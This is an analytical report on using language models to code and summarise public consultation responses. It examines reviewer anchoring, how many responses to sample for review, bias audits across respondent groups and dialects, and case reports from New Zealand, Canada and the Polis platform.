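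Disagreements caused by human error may be common. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), the developers of a tool called Muse examined its apparent errors on two datasets. They concluded that when Muse seemed to have added a wrong code, the human coders had departed from the code's written definition in 66% of cases in a dataset of Reddit posts and 96% of cases in a dataset on sustainability. The developers have an interest in this conclusion, but careless human labels are a problem for any blind test. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) recommends revising the human labels when a disagreement turns out to be a person's oversight.

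People can also prefer a model's output because of its wording. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators chose between codes written by experienced researchers and codes written by a model, and were not told the source of either. They picked the model's 58 times out of 95. They described its codes as concise, specific and well formulated, which may have made them seem more accurate than they were. Hiding the source of a suggestion would not remove this advantage.

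Some reviewers reject or edit the model's suggestions. A coder in *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) rejected the category "Professional (dis)engagement" because the interviewee was still committed to their work. He described his general approach as "upholding human codes over AI codes". In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people marked events in videos and labeled them as normal or abnormal. AI suggestions cut the average time by 23%, and people seemed to use them mainly as starting points to edit, although the researchers do not rule out subtler anchoring. Checking when an event starts in a video is easier than deciding whether a comment mentions "trust".

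Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting some on purpose. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites such an experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Using a second model as reviewer may not help with omissions. In the paper's own tests on clinical notes, model judges were worse at noticing missing content than at checking what was there, and five types of fix failed to make them reliable.

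A department could run the same test by adding wrong labels to 50 comments, removing correct labels from another 50, and counting how many of these changes its reviewers reverse.

### What policy researchers trusted and distrusted

The people who use a summary may check it for different things. For *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 11 experienced policy researchers, including an economist at a central bank, an adviser to a US state governor and a former dean of a public affairs school. The topics were climate change and children's use of social media. Each researcher had 10 to 15 minutes to explore one with a model-based tool and the same time to explore the other with their own methods, without AI. The tool extracted quotes from a Reddit forum, grouped them into themes and counted the quotes in each.

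Participants recorded about two more themes on average with the tool. Seven of the 11 rated its speed positively, and eight rated its ease of analysis positively. All 11 thought it would fit into their work, especially at the start of a project. However, Liu and colleagues counted the themes without testing whether they were accurate or important, and a tool that displays a ready-made list makes it easy to record more themes.

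The participants rated the quality of the data lowest. They wanted to know the age, race, gender and location of the people quoted, and two worried that Reddit over-represents younger people who spend a lot of time online. Participants also asked for links to the original posts. Some distrusted AI in general, but the doubts were mostly about whose opinions the tool had collected. These doubts are sensible, but links and demographic details would not reveal a theme that the model had missed.

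In a second study, the researchers compared the output of a larger version of the workflow with six human-written reports on AI and the economy, from organisations such as Gallup and the Pew Research Center. Two researchers extracted 22 themes from the reports. The workflow found 16 of these in 122,191 Reddit quotes, 16 in 1,058 interviews conducted by a chatbot, and 18 across the two sources combined. It did not find mental health at work or fairness in AI hiring tools in the interviews, probably because the chatbot had not asked about them. The Reddit data also contained proposals missing from the reports, such as a universal basic income.

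This coverage is respectable, but it does not measure how well the model read the text, because a missing theme could mean that the model overlooked it or that nobody raised it. The researchers did the matching without the 11 participants. They also checked three quotes for every theme, but only to confirm that the quotes were genuine.

### Why CAT scored 0.75 blind and 0.93 live

CAT's F1 for theme mapping was 0.75 in blind tests and 0.93 in live ones. The Department for Transport acknowledges that anchoring may have affected the live results, but the tests also differed in other ways. Splitting the blind results by type of question shows how much the material could matter:

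| Test | Questions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, answers by crowd workers | 8 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Blind, real responses on transport strategy | 3 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Live | 7 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Government researchers had coded real responses to three questions, and CAT's blind score on those responses was 0.82. Different datasets and better human labels could therefore explain about 0.07 of the 0.18 gap. This estimate is rough because the scores on the three questions ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

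Most of the remaining gap is in precision, which rose from 0.82 to 0.96, while recall rose only from 0.89 to 0.93. The live reviewers kept nearly all of CAT's labels, while researchers who coded without seeing CAT's output had not assigned a fair number of the labels it chose. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would legitimate alternative codings, because a person may not think of a label but agree with it once they see it.

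Upgraded models probably explain less. The department credits them, along with other improvements, for higher scores in its later live tests of theme generation. But in theme mapping, CAT scored 0.94 on the survey of Kharkiv residents, its first live pilot, and averaged about 0.94 on six later questions about driving tests. The department does not give the model version behind each score, so an upgrade between the blind tests and the first pilot could still have contributed.

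The live reviewers also knew the policy area better than crowd workers. This could raise CAT's score if they recognised correct labels that a crowd worker would miss, or lower it if they spotted more mistakes. Knowing the policy area does not seem to be enough to produce very high agreement, since the kappa between CAT and the department's own researchers was only 0.60 in the blind test.

The two experiments on anchoring suggest how large its effect could be. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, showing people GPT-4's labels closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4's F1 and a perfect score. The figure was about half in the experiment by Choi and colleagues. An effect that large would raise CAT's score from 0.75 to between 0.88 and 0.90, most of the way to 0.93. But both experiments used older models on difficult labels, and their figures include cases where people accepted a suggestion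 because it was correct.

Alternative codings could account for a similar amount. If two-thirds of the labels that CAT assigned but blind coders did not were correct, as the Muse developers found for Reddit posts, CAT's blind precision would rise from 0.71 to about 0.90. This assumption is generous because most of the blind labels came from a majority vote of three people, which removes many individual coders' mistakes.

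The published results can't distinguish between these two explanations. CAT's accuracy on real consultations is likely between 0.82 and 0.93, because the blind score is probably too low and the live score is probably too high.

A department could find out more by randomly assigning the same responses to reviewers who see CAT's labels and reviewers who do not. Where the two groups disagreed, a third group would judge the labels without knowing which group chose each one. If the third group mostly sided with the unaided reviewers, anchoring would be the better explanation.

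### How many responses to read

The Department for Transport used simulations to estimate how many responses officials should read when they check CAT's list of themes. It simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of responses and themes, and recorded how many themes appeared in a random sample of each consultation's responses. A sample counted as a success if it contained at least 95% of the themes. The department then fitted a formula to the results, so that officials can enter the details of their own consultation and get a recommended sample size.

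In the department's example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 themes, and every theme appears in at least 5% of responses. The formula gives a sample of 120 responses. If officials then find themes that CAT missed, they should keep reading until they find no more.

The simplest case needs no simulation. If 2% of responses mention a theme, each randomly chosen response has a 98% chance of not mentioning it, and a sample of *n* responses misses it with probability 0.98 to the power *n*. This falls below 5% at 149 responses. A theme in 0.5% of responses needs 598. To be 95% sure that the sample contains every one of 15 equally rare themes, officials have to read more:

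| Share of responses mentioning each theme | Sample needed for one theme | Sample needed for all 15 themes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 111 |
| 2% | 149 | 282 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,134 |

These figures assume a large consultation and, in the last column, that themes occur independently. The department's recommended sample of 120 is close to 111, so it is sound for themes that at least 5% of respondents raise. But a sample of 120 has a 9% chance of missing a theme that appears in 2% of responses, and a 55% chance of missing one that appears in 0.5%. The department's claim that human review brings the chance of finding all main themes close to 100% therefore depends on what counts as a main theme.

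A sample can also count as successful while missing some themes. If there are 15 themes, it must contain all of them to reach 95%, but if there are 40, it can miss two. The missing themes will usually be the rarest.

A reviewer can also fail to notice that a theme in the sample is missing from CAT's list. If a reviewer noticed this only one time in three, roughly the rate at which the doctors caught errors, the sample for a 2% theme would need to grow from 149 to about 448.

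CAT's users reported taking an average of 160 minutes to review 100 responses. At that pace, reviewing 149 responses to a single question takes about four hours, and reviewing 598 takes about 16. Few departments will spend two working days on each question to find a theme that one person in 200 raised.

Officials can look for rare points with less work by choosing some of the responses deliberately. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) has several models label the same text, and experts revise the label definitions by looking at cases where the models disagree. HyEnA's sampling method instead picks comments unlike those already read. Disagreement between models can't reveal a point that they all overlook, so officials would still need a random sample.

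### Reading before seeing the model's list

CAT's reviewers read their sample after the model has produced its themes, so they already have its categories in mind. Officials could instead read the sample first and list the themes themselves before seeing the model's.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) followed part of this order. One researcher coded a sample of responses before using any model, and a second coder never saw the model's labels. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.49, and human and model agreed at 0.55. The first coder saw the model's labels before completing the full human coding, and later noticed having become more alert to one category, "Obedient". Coding a sample first therefore does not protect later coding from anchoring, which is why the second coder's labels were valuable.

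*DeTAILS* (2025) describes CollabCoder, a tool in which analysts code the data separately, with optional suggestions from a model, and then discuss their differences. This preserves a record of where people disagreed, but an analyst who accepts many suggestions is no longer an independent reader. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), one group of researchers recommended coding by hand first, then having a model propose themes for people to refine. For a large consultation, officials could hand-code only a sample.

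None of these projects randomly assigned people to read the source text before or after seeing the model's themes, so the benefit of changing the order has not been measured. The best indirect evidence is that Choi's unaided experts listed 27 topics, while the aided pair listed 12. A longer list is not always better, but minor themes are easy to delete from it.

CAT's users already read a sample, so reading it before they open CAT's list of themes would add little work, although writing a list takes longer than editing one. It would also test CAT blind in each consultation. If officials wrote down 14 themes before opening CAT's list and 11 of them were on it, CAT would have found 79% of the themes they had identified themselves.

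## Audits of whose words the model misreads

An average score does not show whose comments a model gets wrong. Mistakes spread evenly across commenters make the summary less exact but still roughly fair, while mistakes that fall mostly on people who write in a particular way misrepresent those people's views more than everyone else's. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls these random and systematic errors, and warns that ignoring them can lead to wrong conclusions even when accuracy and agreement between coders are high.

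Suppose 1,000 homeowners and 1,000 tenants comment on a plan to charge for parking permits, and 300 people in each group object to the price. The model misses some of these objections but has no false positives.

| Objections to the price | Homeowners | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Actually made | 300 | 300 |
| Counted, if the model finds 80% in both groups | 240 | 240 |
| Counted, if it finds 90% and 70% | 270 | 210 |

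Overall recall is 80% in both cases. If the model misses objections at the same rate in both groups, the total is too low but the groups still look alike. If the rates differ, homeowners appear to object 29% more often than tenants, and this false gap would pass a standard significance test. Collecting more comments would only make it look more certain.

Uneven errors can also change which concern ranks first. If 330 tenants object to the price and 300 homeowners worry about visitor parking, the model reports 231 people concerned about price and 270 about parking. Price drops to second place because the model misreads tenants' comments more often.

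### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) found uneven errors of this kind in interviews from Bangladesh. Their 2023 working paper of the same title gives the design and results in detail.

The researchers had transcripts of 2,407 open-ended interviews with Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar and with Bangladeshis living nearby. Interviewers asked parents about their hopes for their eldest child. The parents spoke Bengali or Rohingya, and the models worked from machine translations into English. Trained sociologists read 789 of the interviews and marked which of 19 codes, or themes, applied to each answer. The codes included religious aspirations, low educational ambitions and a small budget.

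The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 then coded the same answers. For each code, the researchers gave the models a detailed definition and four worked examples with reasons. They compared the models with iQual, a method that some of the researchers had helped to develop. It trains a small, conventional classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels. They tested every method on 200 interviews kept out of iQual's training.

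| Method | Average F1 | Share of yes-or-no decisions matching the sociologists |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.54 | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 91% |
| Llama 2 | 0.29 | 85% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.27 | 85% |

The language models assigned most codes too often, and they overused some codes far more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found secular aspirations about three times as often as religious ones. A reader of ChatGPT's results would think that religion mattered much less to these parents than it did.

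Ashwin and his co-authors looked for bias by testing whether facts about the parents, such as refugee status, education and income, predicted each method's errors. They found evidence of this for iQual on one code out of 19, about what chance would produce, and strong evidence for the language models on many codes.

These errors could reverse a conclusion. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than their hosts did. In ChatGPT's labels, they did so slightly less often, but not significantly so. Parents also appeared to have low ambitions more often when their eldest child was a boy in ChatGPT's labels, but the sociologists' labels did not support this.

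The Department for Transport points out that the 2025 article found no consistent pattern across groups, codes and models. A department therefore can't apply one correction to everything that refugees said, and would have to measure the errors for each theme.

The results don't show how large the bias would be with a current model. All three models in the working paper are several generations old, and they were poor at the task even on average. A model that makes fewer mistakes can't be as biased in how it distributes them. Translation may also have removed information that the models needed, although iQual's developers let it use translated text too.

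The comparison also gave iQual an advantage, because it learned from hundreds of interviews how these sociologists applied each code, while the language models had only a definition and four examples. If the sociologists understood hosts better than refugees, iQual would have learned the same bias, and the test would have counted it as correct.

Few governments could copy iQual for an ordinary consultation. The interviews available for training contained roughly 7,400 exchanges, while many consultations receive a few hundred replies. The themes also change with every question, so officials would have to start again each time. The researchers seem to have become slightly more cautious, arguing in 2023 that training a small model was "probably preferable" to using a language model and in 2025 that it "may be preferable".

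### Two UK audits that found no bias

The Department for Transport tested whether CAT mapped themes less accurately for some groups than others. About 1,200 people recruited through the website Prolific answered three questions and gave details about themselves. Three crowd workers labelled each answer without seeing CAT's output, so it couldn't have anchored their labels.

The department calculated an F1 score for each answer and estimated how much the average score differed between groups, holding the question and people's other characteristics constant. The last column below gives the smallest difference that the test had an 80% chance of detecting, estimated from the published standard errors. These estimates are rough because the department rounds its standard errors to two decimal places.

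| Comparison | People per question | Difference in F1 | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English not main language, compared with main language | 129 and 1,071 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Disabled, compared with not disabled | 226 and 935 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Aged 60 and over, compared with under 30 | 57 and 417 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GCSEs or less, compared with A-levels | 76 and 208 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
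| Black, compared with White | 270 and 387 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Asian, compared with White | 307 and 387 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mixed ethnicity, compared with White | 202 and 387 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Men, compared with women | 576 and 614 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Only the differences for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents were statistically significant, and F1 was higher for both groups. These differences were not consistent when the department analysed each question separately. All the variables in the analysis together explained about 0.1% of the variation in F1.

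This is good evidence against a large, general bias among people like those in the test. If CAT had found 90% of the themes in native speakers' answers and 70% in other people's, with precision at 0.70 for both, F1 would have differed by about 0.09, and the audit would almost certainly have detected this difference.

It could easily have missed the same bias on a single theme. Suppose 5% of each group mention the cost of childcare, and CAT finds 90% of these mentions for one group and 70% for the other. The extra misses affect only 1% of the second group's answers, so its average F1 falls by at most 0.01. But the published count would understate the second group's concern about childcare by more than a fifth relative to the first group's.

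Ashwin and his colleagues would have been more likely to notice this, because they tested each code separately. The Department for Transport could do the same with its existing data. However, with about 22 themes per question, it would have to allow for some differences arising by chance, and many of the themes would have too few mentions for a useful test.

The department acknowledges other limits. Its sample included only 11 people aged 70 or over and seven with no formal qualifications. Anyone who works through Prolific can probably use a computer and write reasonable English, so the non-native speakers in the test may write more fluently than many who respond to a consultation. The crowd workers may also have misread the same answers as CAT. People drew up the list of themes that CAT used, so the audit could not show whether a list drawn up by CAT would leave out some groups' concerns.

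The Incubator for AI ran a similar audit of Consult during the consultation on health and disability benefits. Respondents could say whether they considered themselves to have a health condition or disability. The Incubator does not publish the size of each group, so the table gives approximate sizes inferred from the width of its uncertainty ranges.

| Health condition or disability | Answers reviewed (estimate) | F1 | Answers that reviewers changed | Answers marked "None of the above" |
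|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 47,000 | 0.819 | 27.0% | 4.41% |
| No | 9,500 | 0.815 | 27.6% | 4.39% |
| Prefer not to say | 4,700 | 0.808 | 25.8% | 5.80% |

With so many answers, the test could probably have detected differences between people who said yes and people who said no as small as about 0.013 in F1, or 1.4 percentage points in the share of answers that reviewers changed. The true limits are somewhat higher, because one person could answer up to 17 questions and answers from the same person tend to be similar.

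The test is therefore much more precise than CAT's, but its measurements are less informative. Reviewers saw Consult's labels before deciding whether to change them. If Consult missed a point more often in disabled people's answers and the reviewers overlooked it too, both F1 and the share of changed answers would stay the same. The audit also counts all disabled people together, though someone with a bad back and someone with a learning disability may write very differently.

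The figures for "None of the above", which only reviewers could choose, are more useful because they give some idea of whose concerns the agreed list left out. The rate was almost identical for people who said yes and people who said no. It was about a third higher for people who preferred not to say, a statistically significant difference.

The Incubator for AI considers this difference too small to matter because Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.02. By convention, a value below 0.1 is less than a small effect. But V is insensitive when both the group and the outcome are uncommon. If people who preferred not to say had received the label twice as often as everyone else, V would still have been only about 0.05. The observed difference amounts to roughly 65 extra answers, and reading them would show whether they had anything in common.

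Two other studies have reassuring results, but about annotators rather than writers. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human annotators on four tasks and found no clear tendency to agree more with annotators of one gender, race or level of education. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) ran 21 tests on three datasets and, after correcting for the number of tests, found no significant differences in model error between groups of annotators. These results suggest that a model doesn't simply adopt one group's way of reading, but they don't show that it reads every group's writing equally well, which is what matters to people who respond to a consultation.

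### Dialect, grammar and language

The Department for Transport and the Incubator both leave a gap in their audits for writing unlike most of the model's training data, where the risk of misreading is probably greatest. The department does not tell the model who wrote each response, so it expects any bias in CAT to come mainly through language. This is sensible, but how someone writes may still affect the model's output.

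For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 pairs of short texts. The two texts in each pair had the same content, but one was in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. He then asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about each text.

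| Question about the text or its writer | Average change in "yes" answers for the dialect version | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Does it express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is it toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The first two results are hard to interpret without human ratings for comparison, because many people would also call the standard version more professional. The result for anger is more worrying for a consultation, since the two versions had the same meaning. If officials used such a model to measure how strongly people felt, some respondents would appear angrier because of their dialect.

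Törnberg did not test theme mapping. The effect may be much smaller there, because it is easier to say definitely whether a comment mentions bus fares than whether its writer sounds angry. But where almost every model is biased in the same direction, a majority vote like CAT's will not remove the error.

Törnberg also put names associated with different ethnic groups into otherwise identical descriptions of people. The differences were much smaller, mostly a few percentage points, and didn't always disadvantage minorities. For example, all 19 models rated people with Arab or Black names as more hireable, which he suggests may be an overcorrection in training. A department can delete names before analysis, but removing dialect means rewriting the comment, and the model that rewrites it may misread it.

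There is less evidence about poor grammar. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) describes an experiment that added errors typical of language learners to text and measured the effect on models' social biases. On one test of racial bias, a small Qwen model's score rose from −2.2 without added errors to 19.4 at the highest error rate, while a larger Qwen model's score barely changed. Other scores fell. The experiment did not measure how well the models understood the text, but it suggests that a department can't predict the effect of poor grammar from tests on a different model.

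People may also misread comments written in poor English. When the Department for Transport asked members of the public about using AI for consultations, some worried that it would be less accurate on such comments, but reasoned that the same was true of human analysts. A fair audit would compare the model's errors on these comments with those of the officials who would otherwise read them.

Results in English may not carry over to other languages, even widely spoken ones. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two smaller models on Germans' explanations of why they take part in surveys. Without extra training, the models were not necessarily better than older computational methods. An earlier study by Mellon and colleagues found language models much better than older methods at coding British respondents' answers about the country's most important problem. The difference could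 come from the language, or from the topic, since people discuss national problems far more often than their reasons for filling in surveys.

CAT's high scores on the survey of Kharkiv residents don't measure this risk. Government translators had put the answers into English before CAT processed them, so CAT did not have to interpret the unfamiliar language.

### Unfamiliar topics and viewpoints

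Older software for finding arguments performed very poorly on new material. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested four small language models of the type common before chatbots. They trained each to recognise arguments in one of 17 collections of sentences, then tested it on the others. The best models had an average F1 of 0.79 on the collection they trained on. In 97% of the tests on other collections, the score was below that, and in 62% it was below 0.65.

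To find out why, the researchers deleted punctuation and words such as "because", "against" and "the", which removed about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". For three of the four models, average scores on unfamiliar collections fell by 0.02 or less. These models had apparently learned which topics usually come with arguments, and made little use of the words that connect a claim to a reason. Part of the problem was that the collections defined an argument differently, so a model could apply one definition correctly and still be marked wrong under another.

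Current models do much better, without needing training on each collection. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, asked models whether sentences on eight topics, such as nuclear energy and the minimum wage, argued for a position, argued against it or made no argument. GPT-5.2 was right 78.0% of the time, compared with about 58% for a specially trained model from the older generation and 68.5% for a combination of that type of model with GPT-4. It was right 91.9% of the time on arguments from debate websites, which only had to be sorted into for and against.

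This is a large improvement, but the topics are among the most debated in the world, and both collections have been public since 2019 or earlier. GPT-5.2's training data may have included the test sentences, and certainly included many like them. The results therefore don't show how well it would handle comments on a new rule for harbour pilots. A better test would use comments written after the model's training ended, about a policy that did not exist before then.

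The models in the study also shared some weaknesses, including trouble with implicit criticism. If someone writes, "Lovely to see the council has found money for another roundabout," a model that takes this literally will count an opponent as a supporter. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026) cites a similar finding by Dunivin and colleagues that ChatGPT could identify general themes but struggled with implicit meaning. Some groups probably use sarcasm and local references more than others, so models could misread their comments more often, even on a familiar topic.

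Testing a model on new viewpoints is harder than testing it on new topics, because nobody can list the viewpoints in advance. In his thesis, van der Meer concludes that existing methods of opinion analysis, particularly those that use language models, are limited in how well they capture the perspectives of minorities. He also found that models make different errors from people. This is a reason to have people check the output, since they will catch more mistakes than a checker prone to the same errors as the model.

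### How well the remedies work

The easiest remedy is to explain unfamiliar terms in the prompt. The Department for Transport does this for CAT, and it should help with acronyms and technical language that officials already know, but not with slang they have never come across. Ashwin and colleagues gave their models long definitions and worked examples and still found bias, though newer models may make better use of such instructions. The department has not published a comparison of CAT's results with and without the added context, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

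Having people code a local sample is more reliable because it measures the errors directly. Officials can then correct the errors, provided they do so separately for each group. In the parking example, dividing each group's count by its own detection rate gives 300 for both homeowners and tenants. Dividing both counts by the average rate of 80% gives 338 and 263, which leaves the false gap in place.

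The rarer a theme is, the more comments coders have to label. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% recall for one group and 70% for another, they need about 62 comments expressing the theme from each group. If 30% of each group's comments express it, coders would have to label about 210 comments per group. If only 5% do, they would have to label about 1,240. A department can therefore check its main themes for bias with a reasonable amount of coding, but seldom its rare ones.

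Officials also need to know which group each respondent belongs to, but many consultations don't collect this information. A coder who doesn't know a dialect may misread comments in the same way as the model, and the audit will then record agreement instead of an error.

Flagging unusual responses takes less work, since people read only what the software picks out. CAT has an optional step that flags responses as irrelevant, incoherent or offensive, and officials can add categories such as personal experience or the perspectives of disabled people. The Department for Transport gives no figures for how accurately CAT flags responses.

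The flags depend on the same model that may have misread the response. If it misses the sarcasm in the comment about the roundabout, it has no basis for flagging the comment. It may also flag some people too often. Nearly all the models in Törnberg's study rated dialect as more toxic, so a filter for offensive content could flag more comments by people who write that way. This would do little harm, and might even help, if an official read every flagged response in full. But if the department set flagged responses aside, it would exclude the people whose words the model is most likely to misread.

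Officials can avoid this dependence by using facts they know without the model, such as whether a response arrived in another language, on paper or through a charity that helps people take part. They could read a fixed number of responses from each of these groups and compare their own labels with the model's. If 2% of the responses to a consultation came on paper, a random sample of 200 would contain only about four paper responses.

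## Case reports from consultations and civic platforms

Unlike the UK departments and the Australian regulator, some governments have used language models on citizens' comments without publishing a test against human labels. Documents from these consultations can show that a mistake happened or that a safeguard was used, but not how common either is. They also record problems that tests rarely cover, such as a minister disputing the result.

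### New Zealand's Regulatory Standards Bill

From November 2024 to January 2025, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation asked for comments on a proposed law that would set principles for good regulation and create a board to judge whether existing rules followed them. The ministry's *Summary of Submissions* (2025) reports 22,821 submissions, 71% by email and the rest through an online form.

The consultancy PublicVoice used a language model to label every submission as supporting the bill, partly supporting it, opposing it or unclear. Ministry staff labelled a sample by hand, and the team refined the model until its labels closely matched the staff's. The ministry does not give the sample size or the rate of agreement. If the team refined and tested the model on the same sample, the match would overstate the model's accuracy on the other submissions.

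Staff read and tagged 939 submissions to find people's reasons. These submissions came from organisations or Māori tribal groups, or were longer than 10,000 characters (about 1,600 words). Another 605 met the same criteria but reused someone else's text, so staff grouped them. For the remaining 93% of submissions, the model recorded a position but staff tagged no reasons. The ministry says staff also read hundreds of other detailed submissions, and it is confident that it captured the full range of views. Even so, a short submission with an original point had little chance of affecting the list of reasons.

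The Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), a February briefing to the minister, gives draft figures that differ from the final ones:

| Position on the bill | Draft, February 2025 | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 19,789 | 20,108 |
| Supported or partly supported | 100 | 76 |
| Unclear | 2,667 | 2,637 |

The number in favour fell by a quarter while the total rose by 265. Officials had warned that the figures might change, but the fall shows how unstable the count of a very small group can be. Labelling errors affect the majority much less. If one in ten of the "opposed" labels were wrong, 79% of submissions would still oppose the bill. But if 1% of those labels were on submissions from people who partly supported it, the number in favour would rise from 76 to 277.

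In July 2025 the Ministry for Regulation (2025) released the model's prompts after a freedom-of-information request. One prompt lists 17 additional situations in which the model should choose "oppose" and has no similar list for support. Most of the 17 describe plain opposition, so the imbalance may have done little harm. Other problems are harder to dismiss:

- A submission that rejects a key part of the bill counts as opposed, but one that disagrees with parts of the bill without opposing all of it counts as unclear. Many submissions would fit both rules.
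- "I'd support the bill if you dropped the board" counts as partial support, while "I don't want the bill unless you drop the board" counts as opposition. Both people want the same thing.
- The second prompt includes a "neutral" label that does not appear in the published results.
- Both prompts have a heading for the online form, so either one heading is wrong or the prompt for emails is missing.

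The prompts don't show how many submissions the model mislabelled. But anyone who reads the prompts can find these contradictions, which is a good reason to publish prompts before a consultation closes.

The public argument was about whether the submissions were genuine. According to RNZ's *The David Seymour 'bots' debate* (2025), David Seymour, the minister behind the bill, said that the 88% opposition reflected "bots" producing "fake" submissions, and later explained that he meant online campaigns. Officials had already told him in the February briefing that they had found no evidence of bots. When someone asked for the evidence behind his claim, the Ministry for Regulation (2025) replied that no such information existed.

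Officials had found many submissions that relied on shared templates, and counted them as genuine. One template offered 100 ready-made sentences about the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The clerk of New Zealand's parliament told RNZ that a committee would probably treat identical submissions as one, while noting how many there were. Duncan Webb, an opposition MP, distinguished copied text from 500 postcards with three handwritten sentences each, which he thought deserved individual reading. Software can easily find exact copies, but submissions that add one original sentence to ten copied ones are harder to handle, and officials most need to read the original sentence.

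### Canada's AI strategy

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal ministry, asked the public 26 questions about a new national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports about 64,600 answers from over 11,300 respondents. A task force of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports.

Models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted the answers into themes and wrote summaries. ISED copied some of this text into its report without marking which parts. ISED says people reviewed the work at several stages and the system put at least 90% of answers in the right category, but does not explain how it measured this accuracy. An error rate of 10% would mean about 6,500 misfiled answers.

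Outside researchers suggested using the experts' reports to help find minority views among the public's answers. This could help the system recognise a rare point that an expert had also made, but it would not help with points the experts had missed.

ISED's report gives no counts for any opinion. It states, for example, that respondents "strongly emphasized" attracting and keeping talent, but not how many mentioned it. Because ISED had published the answers, the news site BetaKit could attempt a count by searching them for keywords. Its *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* found language about AI's economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about its harms in 34.6%. These figures are weak evidence of the balance of opinion, because a complaint that privacy rules hold companies back would count under harms, and people often repeat words from the question.

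The law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the government smoothed over disagreements among its experts. He reports that some wanted to regulate AI quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow its use and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. ISED's summary combines a demand from each side and presents the result as agreement, describing "widespread support for integrating ethical safeguards and streamlined regulatory frameworks".

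Geist compared ISED's summary with summaries by ChatGPT and Perplexity. He had asked those two for areas of disagreement, whereas ISED's system was instructed to identify common themes, and this could explain much of the difference between the summaries. It is also unclear whether a model or an official removed the disagreement, since both worked on ISED's text. ISED does report that the public was divided between optimism and scepticism about AI, but does not give proportions.

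Attard-Frost objects in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that ISED did not disclose its prompts or review procedures, and that respondents could not opt out of having models process their answers. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2025) faced similar questions about privacy and replied that it had no standalone privacy assessment, but that PublicVoice had promised to delete the data and not to use it for training.

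Another law professor, Teresa Scassa, told meadowlakeNOW that a system might not process formal industry submissions the same way as passionate ones from people worried about their jobs. ISED could check this by reporting its success rate separately for organisations and individuals.

The government has since published the strategy, and *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) identifies 20 policies in it. ISED's summary has no counts, so readers can't tell from it how many respondents asked for each one.

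### An early trial on Polis

Polis is an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Software then groups participants who vote alike. Turning the results into a report for a mayor takes dozens of hours of human analysis, so the platform's developers worked with Anthropic to test whether a model could help.

Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, used a 2018 conversation about improving life in Bowling Green, Kentucky. About 2,000 people took part, and *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* counts over 600 statements. The first version of Anthropic's Claude could take in only about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, so the researchers gave it the statements in batches and had it merge the results.

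Claude's list of topics matched what the researchers expected from their own analysis. Its summaries were less useful. For example, Claude wrote that "Group 0 mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". A reader can't tell whether this group thought the crisis was exaggerated or disliked a particular response to it.

The researchers then tried a version of Claude that could take in 100,000 tokens, enough for the whole conversation and each group's votes. In the new summary, one group preferred to treat addiction as a health issue and the other preferred harsher sentences for drug users. Small and colleagues call this a marked improvement and credit the longer context. Their explanation is plausible, but the model and the prompt had also changed, and nobody scored either summary.

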